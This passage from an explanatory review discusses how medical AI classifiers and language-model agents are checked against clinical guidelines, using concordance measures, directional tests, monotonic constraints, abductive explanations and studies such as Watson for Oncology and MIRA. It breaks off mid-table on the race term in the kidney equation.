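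Suppose the physician finds no mistakes in the AI's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. If the AI made mistakes for 3% of patients, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error rate above 3% is therefore unlikely, but a lower rate is still plausible. After 500 patients without a mistake, an error rate above about 0.6% would be unlikely.

These limits assume that the physician recognises every mistake. If she accepted half of the wrong prescriptions, as the pilot study's participants, mostly nurses, did with wrong recommendations, the limits would double to about 6% and 1.2%. She could miss even more after approving dozens of sensible prescriptions, because she would be in much the same position as Dratsch's radiologists after their first 10 correct suggestions.

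Testing can also miss errors that affect only rare patients. If a dangerous combination of circumstances affects one patient in 1,000, there is only about a 39% chance that the first 500 patients will include even one. A weekly sample could easily miss the next one. Knowing what the AI bases its choices on might reveal the problem sooner, if someone thought to look for it.

The short list of treatments limits the harm a mistake can do, much like the safety limits that clinicians wanted for brain implants. But after the first 100 patients, the physician's review can no longer stop a wrong prescription from reaching the patient. To reduce automation bias, the physician could choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, and the developers could count how often the two choices differed.

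## How can a classifier's agreement with clinical guidelines be checked?

A clinical guideline gives reviewers a shared, published standard, whereas physicians who check an AI's prescriptions against their own judgement may disagree with each other. A classifier can agree with a guideline at three levels. It can give the same output as the guideline for the same patients. Its output can change in the right direction when a finding changes, so that a worse blood pressure does not lower the predicted risk. It can also base its output on the findings that the guideline names.

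Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the others. A classifier may refer the same patients that a guideline recommends referring, but do so because it recognises a hospital's X-ray marker, which isn't grounds for referral in any guideline. Another may respond correctly to every finding and still refer too few patients because its threshold is too high. Guidelines are written in prose, so all three checks require turning their recommendations into exact statements first.

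### Turning a guideline into rules

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for possible pancreatic cancer in people aged 60 or over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other findings. These are diarrhoea, back pain, abdominal pain, nausea, vomiting, constipation and newly diagnosed diabetes. A decision table sets out the advice as yes-or-no conditions:

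| Aged 60 or over | Weight loss | Any of the seven findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Consider an urgent CT scan |
| Yes | Yes | No | Rule gives no advice |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Rule gives no advice |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Rule gives no advice |

A computer can apply this table to any record that contains the answers. If the result is "No advice", another rule may still recommend a scan.

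Hospitals need a common format to run the same rules. *A configurable method for clinical quality measurement through electronic health records* describes Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a standard from the health-data organisation HL7. Hospitals can use it to advise doctors about a current patient or to check afterwards whether care met a standard. Experts write the conditions in readable text, which software converts into a form a computer can run. *PathWISE* (2026) explains that the rules then run on patient records in FHIR, another standard format, and that a third standard lets the hospital's software call them at set points in a doctor's work.

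The common record format solves an old problem with Arden Syntax, an early language for medical rules. Each hospital had to define where its own data were stored, and programmers wrote these definitions inside curly braces. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* notes that the difficulty became famous as the "curly braces problem".

Writing the rules still takes a lot of expert time. *PathWISE* cites a project in which specialists helped write 296 rules, and notes that CQL cannot express everything in guidelines. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the rules. It first listed the medical terms in NICE's pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines, then defined how the terms relate to a patient ("has", "was offered"), and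 finally wrote the rules. People can inspect and correct the result of each step.

Three clinicians compared every rule with the original text and judged most of the translations correct. Invented content was rare. The most common error was omission, such as leaving out the word "urgent". Without that word, a classifier could recommend a routine scan and still be counted as following the guideline.

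The researchers also ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The recommendations reached an F1 score of 82.5%, which combines the share of recommendations that were right with the share of right recommendations that the program made. Some errors may have come from how the language model read the patient descriptions rather than from the rules. Either way, an evaluator who used these rules as the standard would sometimes mark a classifier wrong because of translation errors.

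### Where the wording resists translation

Guidelines often use terms that leave room for judgement, such as "possible" and "probable" sepsis, and a programmer has to decide which findings count as each. In *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts*, a study of World Health Organization recommendations, Shivers, Amlung and colleagues (2021) warn that different systems may translate the same guideline differently. They call for clinical validation before anyone uses a translated guideline.

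Converting a guideline into formal rules can also change the strength of its recommendations. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, had a language model formalise drug recommendations, and an expert checked 565 of the resulting rules. About 80% matched the original exactly. In some of the others, "should be considered" had become "recommend". More than half of the errors involved lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for all patients because the sentence itself did not mention diabetes. Exceptions are easy to lose in the same way when they are in a different paragraph from the advice they limit.

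Missing data can lead to errors even when the rule is correct. One of the example rules that Gupta and colleagues used applies to patients who have an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice. In their programming language, "not" means that the record does not contain the finding, so the rule would treat a patient as free of jaundice if nobody had checked. A careful translation needs a third answer, "unknown", and an instruction for handling it.

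Guidelines can also contradict each other. Xie and Du cite an analysis of guidelines on preventing heart disease, in which only 44 of 124 groups of related recommendations were consistent. They then studied 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. They used a logic program to search for pairs of rules with opposing advice that could apply to the same patient.

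Only 37 pairs gave opposing advice for exactly the same group of patients. In another 115, the advice for a subgroup contradicted the advice for the larger group. In the other 2,442, the two groups overlapped. For example, one rule might recommend a drug to protect the kidneys while another warns against it in people with low blood pressure, so the rules conflict only for a patient with both conditions. These figures count pairs of rules, not patients, and one disagreement can produce many pairs if several guidelines contain the same advice. Still, a classifier used for patients with several diseases may be unable to follow every guideline at once. An evaluator should decide in advance which guideline takes priority, or report results for patients with conflicting guidelines separately.

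New editions complicate the comparison further. Many statements in the 2026 sepsis guidelines were new, so a classifier trained on older records learned from doctors who followed different advice. An evaluator can test whether it reproduces past standards by comparing its outputs with the edition in force when each patient was treated, or whether it is suitable now by comparing them with the current edition. Some panels update their advice continually. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of this practice, includes 26 studies on encoding guidelines for computers. One tool it describes links the terms in an encoded guideline to a hospital's own database, so hospitals do not each have to encode the guideline again.

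### Why matching outputs can mislead

Once the rules exist, the simplest measure is guideline concordance, the share of cases in which the classifier's output matches the guideline's recommendation. Take 100 patients whom a doctor might refer to a specialist:

| | Guideline refers | Guideline does not refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier refers | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Classifier does not refer | 10 | 10 | 20 |
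| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two agree on 80 patients, so concordance is 80%. But both refer most patients, and they would often agree by chance. If each referred 80% of patients at random, both would refer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and neither would refer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance alone would therefore produce 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the classifier covers:

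κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value is low here because the classifier agrees with the guideline on only 10 of the 20 patients who should not be referred under it. The 80% figure does not show this weakness.

Kappa depends on how common referrals are. If the guideline and the classifier each referred half of the patients and still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.6. Kappa also counts missed and unnecessary referrals equally. A missed cancer usually does much more harm than a wasted appointment, so an evaluator can give each kind of error its own weight. The next table compares three classifiers on the same 100 patients, counting one missed referral as nine unnecessary ones, the ratio implied by the 10% threshold for ovarian tumours.

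| | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Concordance | Kappa | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 10 | 10 | 80% | 0.375 | 100 |
| More cautious classifier | 2 | 18 | 80% | 0.11 | 36 |
| Refers everyone | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0 | 20 |

All three have the same concordance, and kappa ranks them in the opposite order from weighted harm. If referring everyone does the least harm, as in the last row, then either these patients don't need a classifier or the evaluator has given unnecessary referrals too little weight.

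Another limitation of concordance is that the guideline itself may be wrong about a patient. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols* (Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures a classifier's "relative accuracy", which is the share of patients it gets right among those the guideline got right. A low value means the classifier makes mistakes that doctors would have avoided by following the guideline.

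They tested the measure on the records of 768 women from the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of diabetes. They turned the guideline into two rules. A body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 with a glucose level of at least 126 predicted diabetes, and a BMI of at most 25 with a glucose level of at most 100 predicted no diabetes. A woman with a BMI of 27 fits neither rule whatever her glucose level, so the classifier's answer for her can't be checked against these rules.

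The researchers trained one neural network in the usual way and another with a penalty 2.5 times as large for errors on patients whom the rules classified correctly. Ordinary accuracy was almost identical, at 76.2% and 76.5%, but relative accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The second network identified more of the women who developed diabetes, but a smaller share of its positive predictions were correct. Relative accuracy excludes patients for whom the guideline is wrong or gives no answer. A classifier could help these patients most, so relative accuracy can only supplement the usual measures.

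### Changing one finding at a time

In a directional test, the tester makes one finding worse in a real patient's record, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the classifier again. If the predicted risk falls, the classifier fails the test for that patient.

Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, applied this to bladder cancer that had not grown into the muscle. Their data came from 435 patients in a British trial, of whom 153 had a recurrence. They trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict which patients would have a recurrence. They used published European risk systems to select seven features that should not lower the risk as they get worse. They then moved each feature to the next-worse value found among the patients, for example from tumour stage Ta to the more advanced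 T1, and repeated the test on 50 different splits of the data.

| Feature made worse | Share of tests in which risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive cancer) | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Rate of earlier recurrences | 7.6% | 10.8 |

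The model had partly learned a real pattern. In this trial, the cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with stage Ta and 28.4% of those with T1. Abbas and colleagues think patients with more advanced disease received more intensive treatment, as with the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, but they could not test this with the trial data. Treatment cannot fully explain the model's behaviour, because patients with more tumours did have more recurrences, as doctors would expect, yet the model lowered its risk estimate in about a fifth of the tests on that feature.

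The usual checks did not reveal the reversed responses. The model's AUC was 0.718, which is respectable for this disease, and correcting its calibration left the reversed responses in place. Abbas and colleagues add that SHAP missed the problem too, but their figures show only that it was absent from the standard SHAP plot. The SHAP values for tumour stage had the wrong sign in 94.7% of cases, but the plot ranks features by the size of their effect, and neither stage nor carcinoma in situ reached the top ten. A developer who had checked the signs of all seven features would have found the reversal. Logistic regression also learned it, giving carcinoma in situ a negative weight in all 50 splits, which anyone reading the model could have seen.

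More data may not prevent such errors. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer, using the records of 85,432 patients. Five clinicians answered a survey about which features should always lower the chance of survival as they increase, and the team settled on nine. For each feature, the researchers gave every test patient the same value, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for the other values. Average predicted survival should only have fallen as each feature increased, but it went up and down for tumour stage, a blood marker called PSA and a measure of how abnormal the cells look, even though the model had learned from more than 68,000 patients. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out between patients, which is a reason to test individuals as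 Abbas and colleagues did.

### Building the direction into training

Developers can prevent these reversals with a monotonic constraint, a rule that the model has to obey during training. If a higher value of feature j means worse disease, the constraint on the predicted risk f is

f(x₁, …, xⱼ + d, …, xₙ) ≥ f(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ) for every d > 0.

In a model made of decision trees, each branch point divides patients by a value, such as separating stage Ta from T1. The training program rejects any division that would give the group with worse disease a lower risk. It also limits later branches so that they cannot reverse that order.

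Constraining the seven bladder cancer features removed every violation and left the AUC about the same, at 0.723. In the prostate cancer study, the AUC was 0.77 with and without constraints. When trained on only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained prostate model was more accurate than the unconstrained one, presumably because medical knowledge made up for some of the missing data. Constraints also work for points scores. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), a constraint corrected a score that had rated patients with 3 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the deepest level of coma, as less likely to die than patients with 6.

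A constraint can stop a model from responding to a feature in the wrong direction without making it respond in the right one. The constrained bladder model passes the directional test on carcinoma in situ and tumour stage mainly because it almost ignores them. Carcinoma in situ became the least important of its 18 features, and tumour stage came 17th. Abbas and colleagues consider this safer than a reversed effect. They also cite evidence that, under one common treatment, stage and grade predict whether the cancer will progress or kill the patient better than they predict whether it will return. A model of recurrence may therefore lose little by ignoring them, but a doctor should not take its low score as a sign that an advanced tumour is harmless.

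Evaluators therefore also need to test whether the predicted risk rises enough. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) took the records of intensive care patients who had survived with healthy readings, changed one or more vital signs to dangerous values, and ran models that predict death in hospital on the altered records. When only one vital sign was changed, three models detected just 22% to 38% of the dangerous cases. One neural network's predicted risk barely changed when blood oxygen was low. The same network also gave a patient with a severe brain injury (7 points on the coma scale) a much higher chance of survival than one with a moderate injury (9 points).

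The exact percentages should be read with some caution because doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 artificial cases for this task. The researchers labelled the rest "death" because the readings were in a dangerous range, but real patients with one abnormal reading often survive. Changing a single reading can also create an unlikely patient, such as someone with very little oxygen in the blood but a normal pulse and breathing rate. A model trained without such patients may respond oddly to them, although a doctor would still want an alarm.

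Some findings, such as blood pressure, are dangerous both when very low and when very high, so a constraint that risk must always rise with the reading would be wrong. A test for these findings needs to check instead that risk does not fall as the reading moves further from the normal range in either direction. Logistic regression assigned higher risk to only one end of each vital sign's range, because it fits a straight line to each reading and so its risk can only rise or only fall across the range.

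### Comparing the grounds

A classifier may pass every directional test and still rely mainly on something the guideline doesn't mention. Sirocchi and colleagues looked for this by training small decision trees to imitate their two diabetes networks. For each patient, they compared the conditions in the tree with those in the guideline. The network trained with the extra penalty came closer to the guideline. But the trees only approximated the networks, so a network might not have used every condition in its tree.

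*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses an exact method called abductive explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of a patient's findings that guarantees the model's decision, which means that every possible patient with those findings would get the same decision, whatever their other findings. The set is also minimal, so the guarantee would fail if any finding were left out.

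Under a hypothetical guideline, symptom C is enough to diagnose an illness, while a model outputs "ill" if A or C is present. A patient has A and C but not B. To explain the model's decision, a program starts with all three facts and tries to drop them one by one. It may drop a fact only if the decision would stay the same for all possible values of the dropped facts. Checking that the decision stays the same for some values would not be enough, because the program could then drop facts that matter.

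The program can drop A, because every patient with C is "ill". It can drop the absence of B for the same reason. It cannot drop C as well, because a patient with neither A nor C would be "healthy". The explanation is therefore {C}. If the program had tried to drop C first, it would have ended with {A}. Both explanations are correct, since either symptom alone guarantees the answer "ill".

The audit checks every patient who has a critical symptom, meaning a finding or combination of findings that is enough for a diagnosis by itself. If the model classifies the patient as healthy, the case is misclassified. If it classifies the patient as ill, the program removes the critical symptom and checks whether the other findings still guarantee that classification. If they do, the case is misaligned, because the model didn't need the symptom to classify the patient as ill. Otherwise, the case is aligned.

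Sonna and Grastien used three public datasets to audit a simple neural network, logistic regression and a model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They had no list of critical symptoms from clinicians or guidelines, so they searched the data for combinations that occurred only in patients with a positive label.

| | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or tumours | 569 | 303 | 1,242 |
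| Combination found | Few concave points in the cells' outlines and a low texture value | Woman with typical angina and no major vessels visible on fluoroscopy | Five survey answers |
| Critical cases | 180 | 37 | 16 |
| Misclassified | None | None | Not audited |
| Aligned, best model (SGD) | About 14% | Over 94% | Not audited |

The neural network was the least aligned model on both audited datasets, with about 86% of the heart disease cases aligned. Sonna and Grastien did not audit the mental health data because the combination covered so few people, but they found that the models' positive predictions on that data often depended on US citizenship or medical coverage. The label recorded whether someone had sought treatment, so these features may reflect access to care more than illness.

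The difference between 14% and 94% doesn't measure agreement with any guideline, because the combinations came from the same data as the models. This also makes the absence of misclassified cases unsurprising. The breast cancer labels seem to be reversed. The paper reports 357 positive cases, but the dataset contains 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones, and benign tumours typically have few concave points. The heart disease labels may also be reversed, since the original data contain 139 patients with the disease and the paper reports 165. The audit still measures how much the models depended on the chosen combinations, but these combinations were probably signs of health.

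### Should a correct answer with a second reason count against a model?

In the toy example, the model gives the right answer, and C alone is enough to produce it, as the guideline requires. The case still counts as misaligned under the strict definition, because {A} is also an explanation and does not contain C. This seems too harsh if A is another recognised sign of the illness, since C being sufficient does not rule out other sufficient signs. But if A is a shortcut, such as a hospital's X-ray marker, flagging the case is useful, because the model will classify people with the marker as ill even when they don't have C.

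Sonna and Grastien acknowledge that the strict definition can penalise a model for finding additional reasons. They propose a relaxed definition, under which a case is aligned if the model's answer is positive and at least one explanation contains the critical symptom. The toy case then passes, but it would also pass if A were a hospital marker. The audit is more useful if it lists the explanations that don't contain C and a clinician decides which of them make medical sense.

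Both definitions also miss a more dangerous fault. The table shows how four models would fare on the patient who has A and C.

| Model answers "ill" if the patient has | Explanations | Strict definition | Relaxed definition | Does C alone guarantee "ill"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | {C} | Aligned | Aligned | Yes |
| A or C | {A} and {C} | Misaligned | Aligned | Yes |
| A and C | {A, C} | Aligned | Aligned | No |
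| A | {A} | Misaligned | Misaligned | No |

The model in the third row violates the guideline because it would send home a patient who has C without A. The model passes under both definitions on this patient, since its only explanation contains C. The audit would catch the fault only if the dataset included someone with C alone, whom the model would misclassify.

A more direct check is to fix the critical combination, C, as present and search every combination of the other findings for one that the model classifies as "healthy". If there is none, the model agrees with the guideline's rule for every patient, including those missing from the dataset. C fixes three of the 13 yes-or-no findings in the heart disease data, so a program would need to try only 1,024 combinations of the other ten. Some would describe patients who could not exist, and a clinician would have to rule these out. With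 46 findings, as in the pneumonia data, there would be too many combinations to try one by one, so the program would need a logic solver that can rule out large groups of them at once.

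## How closely do AI systems follow guidelines, and when are they right not to?

Researchers can check every combination of findings when a model has only a few yes-or-no inputs. Systems that advise on a whole case, from the first tests to treatment, take in too much information for that, so researchers run them on a sample of cases and count how often they agree with a guideline or with doctors.

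### Watson for Oncology

IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, in 2015. It developed the program with specialists at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and based it on US national guidelines and American clinical experience. For each patient, Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Hospitals elsewhere compared its advice with the decisions of their tumour boards, the panels of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists who plan a patient's treatment together.

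*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such comparisons from China, India and South Korea. Among the 1,738 patients with a full breakdown, Watson recommended the board's choice for 55%, listed it "for consideration" for 29%, advised against it for 10% and did not list it for 6%. Concordance was therefore 84% if "for consideration" counts as agreement, as it does in the table, and 55% if it does not.

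| Cancer | Patients | Agreement, stages I–III | Agreement, stage IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Colorectal | 398 | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| Lung | 374 | 63.0% | 90.8% |
| Stomach | 107 | 68.8% | 41.9% |

Agreement also varied by country. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that Watson agreed with the board on 93% of breast cancers in an Indian comparison, 79% in a Chinese one and 76% in a Thai one. The disagreements in Thailand often came from regional guidelines, and those in China were mainly due to cost.

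If a board rejects a drug because its patient can't afford it, and a program lists that drug as effective, neither has made a mistake. These studies partly measured how closely each hospital's practice resembled American practice. They also compared the program's decisions only with the board's, so even 93% agreement does not show that either's choices helped patients.

Dutch researchers who planned to test Watson against their national guidelines considered yes-or-no agreement too crude. Their protocol, *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, scores each treatment option from −2 to +2 according to how Watson's advice compares with the guideline's, and adds up the scores for each patient. A program that only lists the right drug for consideration would then not get the same credit as one that recommends it.

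### Language models on real hospital cases

Watson chose among treatments for patients already diagnosed with cancer. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) set a harder task. They used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, pancreatitis, or an inflamed gallbladder (cholecystitis) or colon (diverticulitis). A language model started with only the history of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

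The three models that could attempt the full task were Llama 2 Chat and two related models, OASST and WizardLM. Given all the relevant information, they diagnosed between 59% and 68% of patients correctly. When they had to gather it themselves, their accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. On a subset of 80 patients with all information provided, three hospital doctors in training averaged 87.5% and a more senior one reached 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 points lower than the doctors.

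The guidelines for all four diseases call for a physical examination, preferably as the first step. Llama 2 Chat requested one for 98% of patients, but WizardLM for only 64%. OASST ordered a pancreatic enzyme test, the key blood test for pancreatitis, for only 57% of patients with the disease. The models usually recommended standard treatments, such as removing an inflamed appendix, but they often missed the emergency operations that the sickest patients needed. They also often failed to recognise high laboratory values when given the result and its normal range. The best model recognised 77% of them and the worst 24%.

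Hager and colleagues then presented the same facts in a different order. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis changed by up to 18 percentage points. The best order differed from disease to disease, so a doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis before choosing the order. Extra information could also reduce accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on cholecystitis was 18.5 percentage points higher with only the history and the radiologist's report than with all the information.

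These models have long been superseded, and stronger ones were available even in 2024. The researchers could not use GPT-4 because the rules on using the patient records barred them from sending the records to outside companies. The results are now of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the study's design and the hospital's records.

### Newer systems on the same hospital's patients

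*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent built from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests and prescribes treatment in a copy of a hospital's record system. It correctly diagnosed 88.9% of 574 patients across eight diseases. In a subset of 311 patients, it correctly diagnosed 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians using the same tools. MIRA requested a physical examination for 97% of patients, compared with 88% for the physicians.

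Its prescriptions also followed guidelines more often, by an average of 35 percentage points. The difference would probably be smaller on a real ward. The physicians worked in Germany and treated simulated American patients through an unfamiliar interface, where it is easy to leave out a routine order for fluids or painkillers. A language model did most of the marking, but a physician who checked 256 of its marks agreed with 94.5%.

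In a separate experiment, Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA's decisions about which patients to admit to hospital. They constructed 80 cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and took the right answer from the points scores that doctors use for each disease. MIRA received the findings used to calculate the scores, but not the scores themselves. It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, along with 3 of the 22 pneumonia patients and 6 of the 20 embolism patients who could have gone home. Missing a dangerous clot is worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, but a hospital with few free beds might not accept that many unnecessary admissions.

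By November 2026, researchers had tested newer models on similar patients. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared their system, Decision2Care, with an adapted version of MIRA running on three language models. At each step, Decision2Care gives a probability for every option on a list, such as each test it could order, rather than writing text. Fixed rules then turn the probabilities into actions.

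| System | Correct diagnoses (546 patients) | Drug decisions in line with guidelines (355 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision2Care | 86.5% | 88.2% |
| MIRA with Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 79.7% |
| MIRA with GLM-5 | 89.9% | 58.7% |
| MIRA with GPT-OSS-120B | 86.1% | 65.6% |
| The hospital's doctors, first day | Used as the reference | 81.4% |

The best diagnostician did not follow guidelines most closely, and GLM-5 ranked second in diagnosis but last in prescribing. The right-hand column makes all the AI systems look better than they are, because it covers only patients whom they had diagnosed correctly. Results also varied by disease. Among the 26 patients with a heart attack or heart failure, Decision2Care was right about 67% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 84%, but these figures are rough because there were so few patients.

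Decision2Care was much less sensitive than the 2024 models to how information was presented. When Bao and colleagues reordered the options, reworded the questions or changed the format of the record, its accuracy changed by −2.1 to +1.3 points. They also checked whether it relied on the findings that guidelines name. For 37 patients with pancreatitis, they removed the pancreatic enzyme results and repeated the diagnosis, and accuracy fell by 54 points. Removing any other source of information made no difference. For pancreatitis, then, the system agreed with the guideline on both the diagnosis and the evidence for it.

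Decision2Care's drug orders matched the guidelines far better than they matched what the hospital's doctors had prescribed. Compared with the doctors' prescriptions, its orders had an F1 score of only 40%, and the language models scored between 35% and 40%. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers grouped the drugs. When they counted two blood thinners with the same purpose as one class, Decision2Care's score rose to 51%. Nobody has separated the remaining mismatches into those where the doctors forgot something and those where they had a good reason to do something else.

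### Supplying the guideline text

A model that relies on its training may get a recommendation wrong or use an old edition, so many researchers now include the guideline in its input. AMIE, the system in Liévin, Palepu and colleagues' *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), searches 627 guideline documents before it proposes a plan. It runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. AMIE and 21 primary care doctors, who could use the same documents, held consultations with actors playing patients in 100 scenarios across five fields, including cardiology. Each scenario had three visits.

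Specialists who did not know the source of each plan judged that AMIE's treatments followed guidelines in 91%, 93% and 97% of scenarios at the three visits, compared with 87%, 75% and 79% for the doctors. But the doctors practised in Canada and India, and the guidelines were British. The study's designers also built each scenario around a pair of guidelines, so following them was correct by design, and a doctor with a sound reason to depart from them had little chance to show it.

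Liévin and colleagues measured the effect of a reference text by asking 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, first without the official drug information and then with it.

| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE, easier questions | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| Doctors, easier questions | 46.6% | 67.4% |
| AMIE, harder questions | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| Doctors, harder questions | 41.5% | 47.8% |

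Both gained about 21 points on the easier questions and only 6 or 7 on the harder ones, where finding the right passage is presumably not enough. AMIE's gain would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that Gemini could not answer without the text.

Results from cancer care support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5 with guidelines agreed with a tumour board more often than MedGemma, a medical model, did without them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the guidelines may not explain the result.

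Models make many mistakes even when they are given the relevant guideline. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 7,458 invented patients. GPT-5.2 created the patients by turning each of 440 guidelines into a decision tree and writing a case for every path through it. The guideline contained everything needed for the answer, so gaps in a model's knowledge could not explain its mistakes.

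In one version of the test, the model read a full description of the patient, and in the other it had to ask for the facts one question at a time. The researchers also compared the model's steps with the guideline's in order, scoring the mismatch between each pair from 0 to 1 and averaging the scores. If a model covers the first and third steps of a three-step route perfectly and only half of the second, its mismatch is (0 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 17%.

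| Model | Correct with full description | Mismatch with full description | Correct when it must ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 32.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 44.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 28.4% | 23.7% |

Of these four models, GPT-5.4 followed the guidelines' steps most closely but reached the right answer least often. A concordance figure based only on final answers would hide that difference. All four did far worse when they had to ask for information. GPT-5.4 completed only 75% of its conversations in the required format, but even excluding the unfinished ones, its accuracy would have been at most 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99%, so formatting cannot explain its drop in accuracy.

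MIRA and Decision2Care also had to gather information and succeeded, but their tasks were narrower than the one behind these scores. They chose from menus of tests and dealt with at most twelve common diseases, whereas the invented patients followed thousands of different branches, some of them presumably rare. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), which covers 32,155 recommendations, also found a gap between knowing a guideline and using it. The models it tested, including GPT-5, were better at recognising a recommendation than at applying it in conversation.

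### How firm is the recommendation?

All of these tests count a departure from the guideline as an error. Liévin and colleagues point out that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. They also cite research linking the use of guidelines to better care and fewer deaths, so experience does not justify every departure. Whether a departure is reasonable depends partly on the basis for the recommendation.

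Many guideline panels grade their evidence with a system called GRADE. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high certainty, and evidence from observing ordinary care starts as low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have biased methods, conflicting results or too few patients, and can raise it if the effect is very large. Cardiology guidelines use letters instead. In the American system, level A means several good trials or a pooled analysis of them, level B means a single trial or studies without randomisation, and level C means expert opinion or very limited data.

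In a 2019 *JAMA* paper, Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues counted the levels of evidence behind 2,930 recommendations in 26 American cardiology guidelines. Only 8.5% had level A evidence, 50% had level B and 41.5% had level C, even though cardiology has more large trials than most specialties. A model that followed all of these recommendations would therefore often be following a committee's judgement.

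An evaluator could report concordance separately for each level of evidence, so that ignoring a recommendation backed by three good trials counts for more than ignoring one based on opinion. But a recommendation with weak evidence may still be unsafe to ignore. The sepsis panel's advice to give antibiotics early has little firm evidence behind it, but delaying them could kill a patient.

Guidelines also become outdated. In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues reviewed 17 guidelines from a US government agency and estimated that half would be out of date within about six years. For this reason, researchers who compare a model with past decisions often give it the edition in use at the time. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, the models received the guidelines from the year of each patient's diagnosis.

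Doctors sometimes depart from a guideline because of facts that are missing from the evaluator's data. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma* used a national registry of liver cancer patients. The registry recorded the size and number of tumours, but not their exact location in the liver, how close they lay to blood vessels or whether a surgeon could remove them. If the guideline favoured surgery and the doctors chose something else, they may have seen on the scan that surgery was impossible.

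### The race term in the kidney equation

A guideline can also be wrong for a whole group of patients. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The equation in wide use in the United States from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it was

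eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

where eGFR stands for estimated glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood that the kidneys filter per minute. The table gives the result for a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5.

| Equation | eGFR |
|---|---|
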